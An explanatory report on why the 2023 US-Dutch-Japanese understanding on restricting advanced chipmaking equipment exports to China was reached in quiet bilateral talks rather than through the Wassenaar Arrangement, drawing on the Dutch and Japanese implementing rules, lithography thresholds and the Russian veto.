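# Why allied chip export controls were agreed in quiet bilateral talks rather than standing forums

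## Chipmaking machines, export licences and the ways allies can agree

Export controls are rules that forbid firms from sending certain goods abroad without their government's permission. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from making the most advanced computer chips. It could not do so alone for long, because some of the machines needed to make them come only from the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. They never published it, and the Netherlands and Japan carried it out later that year through their own national rules.

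Governments could already discuss controls of this kind in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a body of 42 states founded in 1996. It keeps a common list of arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) and changes the list only by consensus. It is a standing forum, with members, regular meetings and a decision procedure that outlast any one deal. But the allies reached the January 2023 understanding in quiet talks, and no standing forum produced anything comparable.

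### The machines and their makers

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon, the wafer, and a lithography machine prints the pattern of each layer with light. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market, describes its machine as a projector. Light passes through a blueprint four times larger than the intended pattern, and the optics shrink the image onto light-sensitive silicon. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints again until the wafer is full. A chip can have a hundred or more layers, and chipmakers keep their best machines for the layers with the finest detail.

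How fine that detail can be depends largely on the wavelength of the light (λ) and the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The smallest printable feature is k₁ × λ / NA, where k₁ stands for the rest of the printing process. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. ASML began putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer in 2003, according to its *Lenses and mirrors*. The water lets the NA rise above 1, to as much as 1.35, and gives immersion DUV its name.

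Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Their advantage comes from the wavelength of their light, which is 13.5 nanometres according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Most materials, including lenses, absorb this light, so the machines use mirrors in a vacuum. They produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The ratio λ / NA is about 143 nanometres for immersion DUV and about 41 for a standard EUV machine with an NA of 0.33, so at the same k₁ the EUV machine's features are about three and a half times finer.

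A chipmaker without EUV can expose the same layer several times on an immersion DUV machine, a technique known as multiple patterning. This produces more advanced chips than a single exposure would allow, though it takes longer and reduces quality. Immersion DUV therefore became a diplomatic issue. The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a few weeks after the January 2023 talks. By 2022, the open question in lithography was how far the restrictions should extend to less advanced machines.

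ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make immersion DUV machines, and Canon, also Japanese, sells older types. In 2019 Dutch and Japanese firms held more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the machines that do the printing. American companies are strong in the other manufacturing steps. Applied Materials and Lam Research share the lead with Japan's Tokyo Electron in depositing and etching thin layers of material, and KLA leads in inspection, according to DQ India's *Who really controls chip supply?*. Some of the American niches are near-monopolies. ETO's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts Applied Materials' share of rapid thermal processing tools at 90 percent. The United States could therefore badly harm China's chip industry by itself, but it had no lithography machines to withhold.

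Chinese factories still depend on foreign lithography to make chips in large volumes, but China has made progress since early 2023, when it was fair to say that it could not make advanced lithography machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun to produce immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The newspaper's source expected the machines to need further testing and put them far behind ASML's. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it is still years from production. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's best-known lithography firm, claimed to buy more than 90 percent of the key components for its chipmaking systems in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography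 ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), though where the parts come from does not show how fine a pattern the machines can print.

### Export licences and the rules of 7 October 2022

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Before shipping a machine, a firm checks whether the machine is on the national control list and whether the destination requires a licence. Some governments also require a licence for unlisted goods if the buyer is on a blacklist or intends a forbidden use. If the firm needs a licence, it applies for one, and officials decide under a review policy. Some policies call for case-by-case review, in which officials consider factors such as the level of the technology and who the customer is. Others set a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve.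 CSIS describes this as effectively a ban.

A government can tighten export controls by adding to its control list or, much less visibly, by changing how it reviews licence applications. A new list entry is normally public, but a government can move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial by instructing its own officials. CSIS expected that the Dutch might never publish such a change.

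On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, brought in new rules on sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. According to the Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), American suppliers now needed a licence to sell anything to a Chinese plant that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while those for plants owned by multinationals were reviewed case by case. For the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, this meant a presumption of denial on all American equipment for its 14-nanometre plants, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy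 general-purpose tools. Washington had "briefed and consulted" its allies, but it imposed the rules before they had agreed to do the same. In the text of the rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), Bureau officials called the new control on chips unilateral and promised to replace it if a multilateral regime adopted one.

### Backfilling

CSIS gives two reasons why the United States acted before its allies. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, and Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Acting first risked backfilling, in which suppliers in one country make the sales that another country has barred its own suppliers from making. An American official quoted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* conceded that the controls would "lose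 effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us."

Backfilling may come later, since the rules named eleven types of equipment that had no foreign substitute. Dutch and Japanese firms had mostly stayed out of the product lines where American firms dominated, because entry would have cost billions of dollars in research for a small and unprofitable share. An American ban makes entry more attractive, because a newcomer can sell in China without facing its strongest competitor, and a firm established there could go on to challenge the Americans elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Both figures are judgements, and the first now looks too long for some tools. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports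 that Chinese vendors are near or past parity in mature types of cleaning, etching and deposition equipment, while their share is about 18 percent in lithography and zero in EUV.

A ban also hurts the restricted exporter if foreign competitors can take its lost sales. *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress (Casey, 2023), gives this as the second reason to coordinate controls. Later trade figures are consistent with this concern. A congressional investigation found that Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in 2024, and that ASML and Tokyo Electron had substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese buyers as Washington tightened its rules on American firms (Taipei Times, 2025). These sales do not prove that Dutch or Japanese machines replaced particular American ones, but they show how much money an ally gives up by joining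 the controls. Even under the present restrictions, China accounted for roughly 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026.

### Three distinctions of form

Calling the January 2023 understanding informal, bilateral and non-binding makes three separate claims, which are easy to confuse. Confusing them leads to mistaken explanations of why the allies chose quiet talks.

A formal agreement is a treaty that creates duties under international law, while an informal agreement is a commitment between governments that creates no such duties. Casey notes that analysts class all coordination of export controls, past and present, as informal. That includes CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated controls against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and Wassenaar, despite its founding documents, working groups and annual plenary meetings. The January 2023 understanding was therefore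 not unusual in being informal, but its lack of a standing body could set it apart.

Most of the bargaining was bilateral, between Washington and The Hague and between Washington and Tokyo, but the talks of January 2023 ended with all three governments in one room. A plurilateral deal has more than two parties but far fewer than all. Casey calls this type of cooperation ad hoc plurilateral coordination, in which a small group pursues a specific aim without founding an institution.

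The understanding created no duty in international law, and some officials told CSIS that even "deal" was too strong a word, since details remained open. The national rules that followed are ordinary law, so ASML and Nikon must obey them whatever the legal status of the understanding. A government can also lose by breaking a promise that has no legal force. When the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2022, it exempted goods made in countries that adopted substantially similar controls from its new licensing requirements. Although no treaty required it, 37 countries committed to adopt such controls. The offer relied on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

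| Arrangement | Governments | Standing forum? | Duty in international law? | How it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 at most | Yes | No | National rules; any member could veto an exception |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, from 1996 | 42 | Yes | No | National rules; each member decides its own licences |
| Controls on Russia, 2022 | United States and 37 others | No | No | National rules; US exemption for those who matched |
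| January 2023 understanding | 3 | No | No | National rules |

### Three rival answers

The simplest explanation is that the standing forums were blocked. Russia is a member of Wassenaar, where a single objection can stop a change to the list, and CSIS judged that consensus there was unfeasible on anything of geopolitical weight. This explains well why the allies went around Wassenaar, but not why three governments that could agree with each other did not set up a small body of their own, as Western governments had done with CoCom.

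Another explanation is that the allies wanted political cover. Without a public agreement, the Dutch and Japanese governments could present the controls as their own decisions and make themselves less of a target for China. CSIS thought this was probably why all three governments kept so quiet. But a wish for cover explains the silence better than it explains the lack of an institution, because CoCom was a standing forum that also worked in secret. Its members never published its control lists, and Casey reports that the secrecy allowed plausible denial.

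The last explanation is that the United States has more power over its allies when it negotiates with them one at a time. In a body that decides by consensus, every ally has a veto and several can resist together, but an ally negotiating alone faces the full leverage of American technology and the American market. That would explain why so much of the bargaining was bilateral. It fits less well with the three-way meeting at the end, or with CSIS's account, in which the administration succeeded because it took its allies' concerns seriously.

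All three explanations could be partly true, but each would leave different evidence. If blocked forums were the main cause, the allies should have been willing to make the same deal openly in any working forum. If they needed the cover of private talks, they should have been reluctant to accept the same terms in public. If American power decided the matter, the controls should be closer to what Washington asked for than to what The Hague and Tokyo would have chosen on their own.

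## What the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023

Outsiders know of the January 2023 understanding only through press leaks, a few guarded remarks by officials, and the rules that the Dutch and Japanese governments issued months later. These sources establish that, at its core, the two allies agreed to restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China and to keep their firms from replacing American sales that Washington had barred. There is much less evidence of how strictly they promised to apply their rules or what they refused to do.

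### The EUV licence of 2018

The Dutch government had already stopped one sale to China after private American pressure. In 2018 it gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, which relied on people familiar with the effort. At the time, the United States could require a licence for many high-tech goods shipped to China from other countries if American components made up more than 25 percent of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine, but one of the sources said it fell below that threshold, so Washington would have to persuade the Dutch to stop the sale.

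American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks, and some of them met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. On a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, the deputy national security adviser raised the sale with Dutch officials. Rutte also received a classified intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology.

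ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. A public database kept by the Dutch foreign ministry showed no new licence in the following eight weeks, when the government would normally consider a renewal, and ASML did not ship the $150 million machine. Reuters concluded that the pressure "appears to have worked". The timing is consistent with that, but the Dutch government never gave a reason. A spokeswoman said only that licensing was a matter of sovereign discretion and that the ministry did not comment on specific cases.

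The Dutch government could do this quietly because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a licence to export them. Officials did not grant one, which required no new rule or announcement. In December 2020 the cabinet went on to adopt a special framework for judging licence applications for semiconductor technology. It informed parliament in confidence, as the trade minister disclosed two years later in a letter published as Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). Under the framework, officials are to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid strategic dependence on others, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. According to the letter, the way officials weigh these aims may change over time.

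Immersion DUV machines were not on the Wassenaar list, so the Dutch government could control them only by introducing a new, public licence requirement. It could still keep secret the agreement behind the requirement and the policy for deciding licences.

### From separate meetings to the Washington talks

The United States had been pressing Japan and the Netherlands to extend export controls beyond EUV machines since well before it issued its own controls in October 2022. It still needed their consent after that, because the foreign direct product rule in those controls covered advanced chips made abroad with American technology but not the machines that make chips (Swanson 2023, *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, New York Times).

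In November 2022, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, planned a trip to the Netherlands. Washington wanted ASML to stop selling immersion machines to China, according to AJOT's *US to amp up pressure on Dutch to block chip gear sales*. People familiar with the plans did not expect the visit to produce an agreement. It was part of continuing bilateral consultations that also covered other technology issues.

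By 12 December Bloomberg had reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join the controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, confirmed that talks had taken place and praised their "candor", but declined to pre-empt any announcement. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said he had discussed export controls by telephone with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, but declined to say more, according to Reuters' *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions as China pushes back* (2022).

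The allies had a commercial worry much like the American one, that a competitor might replace ASML and Nikon in any part of the Chinese market they left. That same month the Commerce Department put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) on its trade blacklist, making it harder for the company to buy foreign parts such as light sources and mirrors. CSIS thought the blacklisting had probably helped to win the allies over.

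The pace picked up in January. Nishimura called closer cooperation on export control "absolutely imperative" in a speech in Washington (South China Morning Post, *Japanese official signals Tokyo will join US chip ban against China*). Biden then received the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers separately. He met Fumio Kishida of Japan on 13 January, and *Biden, Kishida held 'very productive' talks on China export controls* (Brunnstrom and Martina, 2023) reported good progress on export controls.

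The Dutch were more reserved in public. Two days before Rutte's visit on 17 January, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said on television that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American restrictions and was consulting European and Asian allies, according to Reuters. The official American account of the visit, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Mark Rutte* (2023), mentions only "secure supply chains and critical technologies". But when reporters asked about chip exports, Biden's press secretary said, "It did come up in their conversation," according to International Business Times' *U.S. President Biden and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte meet* (2023).

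The earlier meetings had each been between the United States and one ally, but on Friday 27 January Dutch and Japanese officials were both in Washington for talks led by Sullivan. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said the talks covered the security of emerging technologies, aid to Ukraine and other issues.

### How the deal came out

Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) appeared the same day. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some" immersion machines and that Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. The governments did not plan to announce anything, and the legal work could take months. Swanson's source also said the deal covered some deep ultraviolet machines, and she expected the negotiations to continue. The Associated Press had its own source, but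 *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) described the deal as restricting "materials" used to make chips, which shows how little detail had become public.

Officials did not deny these reports or add details. Biden told reporters that the talks had touched on semiconductors but that "a lot of it is private". Kirby declined to say whether there was a deal, and Rutte said only that his government communicated about the subject in a very limited way. On 31 January, Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, said at an event in Washington, "We can't talk about the deal right now," and suggested that reporters try "our friends in Japan and the Netherlands". Alper and Shepardson (2023) called this the most direct acknowledgement by an American official so far.

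The allies disclosed no more. Nishimura said that day that he was aware of the reports but would not give details on a diplomatic matter, according to his ministry's transcript, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (METI, 2023). ASML told investors on 28 January that governments had taken steps "towards an agreement". In April, China's representative was still asking at the World Trade Organization, "Does the agreement exist?", as Cyril Ip reported in the South China Morning Post.

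The three governments plainly reached a deal. Several news organisations reported it from their own sources within days, and Graves declined to discuss it, which he would be very unlikely to have done if there were no deal. The leaks are much weaker evidence of its terms. The leaked accounts consistently include some immersion machines, but none gives a technical threshold, a licensing policy or anything the allies received in return.

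### What CSIS confirmed and what it inferred

In the CSIS analysis, Gregory Allen and Emily Benson tried to fill this gap. People with knowledge of the deal confirmed to them that the allies had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and to prevent backfilling of American equipment. Allen and Benson worked out the rest from public evidence about the market, the American rules and Dutch law.

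Japanese firms dominate the market for the tools that process the light-sensitive coating on the wafer and for the electron-beam tools that make the blueprints for each layer. This dominance suggested that the tools were worth controlling, so CSIS expected the deal to cover them as well as chip-printing machines.

The American rules targeted advanced logic chips, meaning those of 16 nanometres or below, so Washington's negotiators would presumably have asked for controls on the lithography machines needed to make them. CSIS ranked five types of machine, from EUV at the top, through immersion DUV and two kinds of DUV that work without water, down to I-line, a technology from the 1980s. The Dutch already withheld EUV, and I-line is no use for advanced chips. Of the three kinds of DUV that remained, Allen and Benson judged that the controls would cover immersion but not the other two.

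The three governments had several reasons to keep the control narrow. In 2021 a US government commission on artificial intelligence had recommended that they move towards refusing China both EUV and immersion machines, to hold back its chip production at 16 nanometres and below. SMEE was already marketing both kinds of dry DUV machine, and although its products were far inferior, a control is less effective when the buyer has another supplier. A narrow control would also be easier for the rest of Europe to join later.

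Dutch law also implied that a new deal had to involve something other than EUV, because the government's authority under the Wassenaar list covered only EUV, which it already controlled. CSIS also noted that the American rules emphasised China's nuclear and missile programmes. It read this partly as a reminder to the Dutch government that EU law lets a member state control unlisted goods connected with such weapons.

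This reasoning is careful, but most of it concerns what Washington would have asked for and what the Dutch could legally do, neither of which settles what the allies conceded. It would be circular to infer the deal from American preferences and then cite it as proof that the Americans got their way. The national rules are better evidence because the Dutch and Japanese governments wrote them.

### The Dutch order

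The Dutch rules came first. On 8 March 2023, just under six weeks after the Washington talks, Schreinemacher wrote to parliament that the cabinet would introduce a national licence requirement for some chipmaking equipment. The letter, published as Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), names neither China nor the understanding. It presents the measure as the cabinet's own conclusion from technological developments and the geopolitical context, and adds that talks with "international partners" had also shown the need for national controls. The measure would cover technologies in which the Netherlands had a unique and leading position, such as the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment. The minister wrote that these mattered in combination with other advanced technologies made elsewhere, which is about as close as the letter comes to describing a division of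 labour among allies.

The government published the order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. Exporters need a licence to send listed items anywhere outside the European Union. The list covers lithography machines, the protective films used in EUV machines, equipment for making those films, and three narrowly defined types of equipment for depositing or growing thin layers. It also includes specially designed parts, software, and the technology needed to develop, produce or use the listed equipment.

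The lithography entry has two tests for machines that use light of 193 nanometres or longer. The first is that the smallest printable feature must be 45 nanometres or less. It is calculated as K × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture of the lens, and officials set K at 0.25. An immersion machine with an NA of 1.35 comes out at about 36 nanometres and meets the test. A machine without water between the lens and the wafer cannot reach an NA of 1, so its result stays above 48 nanometres and it is not controlled. If officials had set K above about 0.31, the immersion machine would also have come out above 45 nanometres and would not have been controlled.

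The second test is overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one already printed on the wafer. This alignment is especially important in multiple patterning. A machine needs a licence only if its maximum overlay error is 1.50 nanometres or less. ASML took the Dutch measure to cover its NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023), which left older immersion machines free of the new requirement.

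### Japan's 23 items

Japan moved a little later and denied any connection. On 10 March, six weeks after the Washington talks, a reporter asked Nishimura how Tokyo would respond to the Dutch announcement. He said Japan "has not decided on any policy at this time", in a press conference published by METI. Three weeks later, on 31 March, his ministry released draft rules for 23 types of equipment and opened them to public comment until 29 April. Tokyo may have agreed on a direction in January without settling the details, but three weeks would have been a short time to draft 23 technical entries.

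On 4 April, when a reporter asked about Chinese protests, Nishimura replied that Japan did not intend "to follow suit with the United States" and had no particular country in mind, according to METI. The ministry issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July, before the Dutch order did.

The Japanese list is much broader than the Dutch one. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023) lists eleven items for depositing thin layers, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) reports that the number of controlled equipment categories rose from 10 to 33. The rules apply to every destination, but licensing procedures differ between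 groups of countries, so the rules can restrict some buyers more than others without naming a target.

### How well the inference held up

The published rules matched both points that CSIS's sources had confirmed, but matched the inferred details less closely. Both countries now controlled advanced lithography. Nineteen of Japan's 23 items are outside lithography, many of them in deposition and etching, where Tokyo Electron competes with the American suppliers and would have been well placed to take their sales.

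| What CSIS expected | Basis | What the published rules contain |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced lithography | Confirmed by sources | In both countries' rules |
| No backfilling of American equipment | Confirmed by sources | Consistent with Japan's 19 other items and the Dutch deposition entries |
| A line that takes in immersion DUV | Inferred | The Dutch order covers only the newer immersion machines |
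| Related components, and perhaps expertise | Inferred | The Dutch order covers specially designed parts, software and technology |
| Perhaps materials and chemicals | Speculative | No chemicals in the Dutch order, and no category for them in Japan's |
| No need for new Dutch legislation | Inferred | Correct: a ministerial order was enough, under a different EU provision from the one CSIS had picked out |
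| Stricter treatment of Chinese-owned plants | Inferred | Not in the Dutch order or in Japan's equipment list |

Washington had pushed for an end to ASML's sales of immersion machines to China, but the Dutch order restricted only some of them. In October 2023 the United States placed its own restrictions on certain less advanced immersion machines bound for a limited number of Chinese plants, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). This suggests that The Hague did not give Washington everything it wanted in January. But the negotiators may have agreed on the narrower restrictions and American demands may have grown later, and there is no way to tell without the text of the agreement.

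The Dutch order also controls only listed items and lacks a central feature of the American rules, which barred even general-purpose equipment from Chinese plants making advanced chips. An older ASML machine therefore needed no licence under the order, whatever the Chinese buyer planned to make with it.

### The part that stays hidden

A control list shows which exports need a licence, but not how often officials grant one. CSIS expected the allies to adopt the American presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants, but the Dutch and Japanese governments publicly described a milder policy. Schreinemacher told a member of parliament in April that officials would judge each application on its own merits and "in a national context" (Eppink and Schreinemacher 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Nishimura said that the Japanese measure was not an export ban and that firms could export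 where there was no risk of military use.

These statements do not rule out a private promise to refuse most Chinese applications, since officials can review every case individually and still refuse nearly all of them. ASML seems to have had some idea of what to expect. In March it assured investors that the controls would not have a material effect, citing its "expectation of the Dutch government's licensing policy" (*Statement regarding additional export controls*, 2023). The explanatory note to the Dutch order forecasts 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, few enough for ministers to take a close interest in each one.

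The promise on backfilling is just as hard to check, because nobody outside the three governments knows how broad it was. The rise in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese buyers up to 2024 therefore does not prove that either ally broke it.

On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023, affecting a small number of customers in China. ASML had expected the order to cover both models. The government had therefore licensed some controlled machines for China after September 2023, so the order had not worked as a complete ban. The government may have meant the licence as a transition period for customers' existing orders, or it may have granted it on the merits and then changed its mind. The order lets the minister withdraw a licence on grounds of foreign and security policy, and the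 policy itself is unpublished.

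## Why the existing forums could not carry the agreement

In a March 2023 letter to the Dutch parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer, Schreinemacher announced that the cabinet would control more chipmaking equipment and explained why it would act nationally. She wrote that the cabinet preferred to impose controls together with other countries, since they work best that way, and that it would submit proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement. But Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia could block the proposals, so she thought agreement unlikely. The Netherlands would set up its own list in parallel.

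Her explanation is convincing but incomplete. Wassenaar could not adopt the controls in 2023, and the European Union could hardly do so without it. But Wassenaar only decides which goods need a licence. The allies also had to agree on how to treat Chinese applications and how to prevent backfilling, which would have required separate talks even if Russia had cooperated.

### The factor K

Immersion DUV stayed off the Wassenaar list because of how members calculated the smallest feature a machine can print. The lithography entry in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) requires a licence for a machine that prints on wafers if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, as EUV light does, or if its minimum resolvable feature size is 45 nanometres or less. Immersion DUV uses light of exactly 193 nanometres, so its status depends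 on the feature size.

Wassenaar used the formula that later appeared in the Dutch order, wavelength × K / numerical aperture, but its members had fixed K at 0.35. An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 therefore has a calculated resolution of 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, and falls outside the control. It would need an aperture of 1.50 to reach the 45-nanometre threshold.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Result with K = 0.35 | Result with K = 0.25 |
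|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV without water | 193 nm | below 1 | above 67 nm | above 48 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 50 nm | about 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 14 nm | about 10 nm |

The theoretical minimum for K with a single exposure is 0.25, so Wassenaar's figure understates what a good immersion machine can print. The formula also ignores multiple patterning. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has argued that this technique lets even some older types of DUV machine print features below 45 nanometres. CSIS accepted that this might be true in theory but thought it would be extremely difficult to make advanced chips that way at a competitive quality and price.

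Lowering K to 0.25, as the Dutch did in June 2023, applies the controls to any 193-nanometre machine with an aperture of about 1.07 or more, unless the overlay test exempts it. In September 2024, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) left K at 0.25 but extended the licence requirement to exempted machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres.

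Wassenaar could have made the same change by rewriting a few lines, and its members had the technical knowledge to do it. By December 2022 their list already included the blank plates for EUV masks, software for calculating EUV mask patterns, and design software for gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in the most advanced chips. But they had no way to add immersion DUV over a member's objection.

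### The Russian veto

The three governments had good reason to expect a Russian veto when they met in January 2023. Western governments had imposed broad export controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and CSIS wrote that Moscow had made clear it would veto any proposed change to the list. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, argued in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that Russian membership had made consensus on anything "virtually impossible".

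Later records confirm that Russia blocked some changes, but members still agreed on others. The international control regimes made only a limited number of changes in 2024, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) attributes to Russia's behaviour. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that in 2025 a Russian veto had stopped several additions to the Wassenaar list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among other things, but does not mention chipmaking equipment. Russia seems to have allowed routine updates while stopping additions that mattered more to its opponents.

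It is harder to establish that Russia blocked a lithography proposal in particular, because Wassenaar's members keep their proposals and discussions confidential, but the indirect evidence is fairly strong. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes a European Parliament research briefing which says that in September 2025 the Commission added technologies Russia had blocked, including chipmaking equipment, to the EU's own list. *Technical Proposals*, an undated annex on a Latvian government website, contains a lithography entry in Wassenaar's numbering, with the Dutch values of 0.25 for K and 1.50 nanometres for overlay. Schreinemacher had promised to submit proposals, so the Netherlands probably put its immersion control to Wassenaar and met a Russian objection.

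The other members could not remove Russia. Reinsch noted that Wassenaar has no expulsion mechanism, and he expected several members to oppose removing it, which would leave "Wassenaar minus three or four" rather than minus one. Molnár (2026), who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, still counted 42 members in his *General Debate Statement* that August.

Even with a cooperative Russia, Wassenaar would have been slow, because its members make decisions at one plenary a year. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), they met on 30 November and 1 December 2022, for the first time since 2019 because of the pandemic. The Washington talks came eight weeks later, so the next regular chance to change the list was in December 2023. The European Union would then have needed most of another year to update its common list. The Commission adopted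 the regimes' 2023 changes in September 2024 and published them that November. The Dutch order took effect on 1 September 2023, before the next Wassenaar plenary.

### What a new entry would have left open

Adding immersion DUV machines to the Wassenaar list would have obliged members to require licenses for exporting them, but not to refuse any application. Wassenaar's founding documents give each government sole responsibility for allowing or denying a transfer. EUV machines were already on the list when the Dutch government licensed the 2018 sale to China.

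Even with an agreement at Wassenaar, Washington would have had to negotiate separately with The Hague and Tokyo over how they would treat license applications for exports to China, and over a promise not to backfill lost American sales. Wassenaar's members report certain transfers to each other twice a year, but they cannot force another member to follow the controls, according to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*.

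Wassenaar's purpose was another obstacle. Unlike CoCom, it has no specific target country, and members choose goods for their technical characteristics and connection with weapons. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the American chip industry's trade group, argued that most members would therefore reject additions aimed at one country unless the goods were directly related to weapons. The association represents companies that lose sales when governments tighten controls. Its argument is also weaker for immersion DUV than it might seem, because Dutch officials justified their order partly by the use of advanced chips in weapons. They also wrote the rule without naming a target country, though it is aimed at one, and Wassenaar could have used the same wording.

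The association's argument is stronger on licensing. The United States had adopted a stricter policy for Chinese-owned plants than for foreign-owned plants in China, and such a policy would not fit in a list of technical specifications. Any private promises on licensing would have stayed outside Wassenaar even if every member had approved the new entry. The Russian veto thus explains why the Netherlands put the machines on a national list, but it cannot be the whole reason for the quiet talks.

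### The European route and the two Articles 4

The European Union's common list of dual-use goods, Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, applies in all 27 member states. The Commission can amend the list under Article 17, and the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments then have two months to object. But the amendments must follow commitments that the member states have accepted in the international regimes, so a Russian objection in Vienna could also keep a machine off the European list.

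WorldECR reported that the European Commission thought it could not adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except on surveillance technology, because the member states belong to the regimes and the Commission does not. The member states could ban exports through the Council, as they did against Russia in 2022, but CSIS noted that this required unanimity.

A member state can act alone, however, and in early 2023 analysts pointed to two provisions that the Dutch might use. CSIS expected them to use Article 4 of the Regulation, which lets a government require a licence for unlisted goods that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. In *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), the law firm Mayer Brown pointed instead to Article 9(1), which lets a government prohibit exports of unlisted dual-use goods, or require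 a licence for them, on grounds of public security.

Mayer Brown was right, although the order is easy to misread. The "Article 4" cited in its opening lines is Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree. According to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, this national provision rests on Article 9 of the EU Regulation.

Under Article 4 of the Regulation, an exporter needs a licence if it knows, or the authorities tell it, that the goods are meant for a forbidden purpose. To stop sales of immersion machines that way, the Dutch government would have had to connect Chinese buyers with weapons programmes. It instead used Article 9, which allowed it to define the machines by their specifications and require a licence for every destination outside the EU. In the explanatory note, officials still mentioned advanced weapons, but they also referred to the long-term security interests of the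 Netherlands and its allies.

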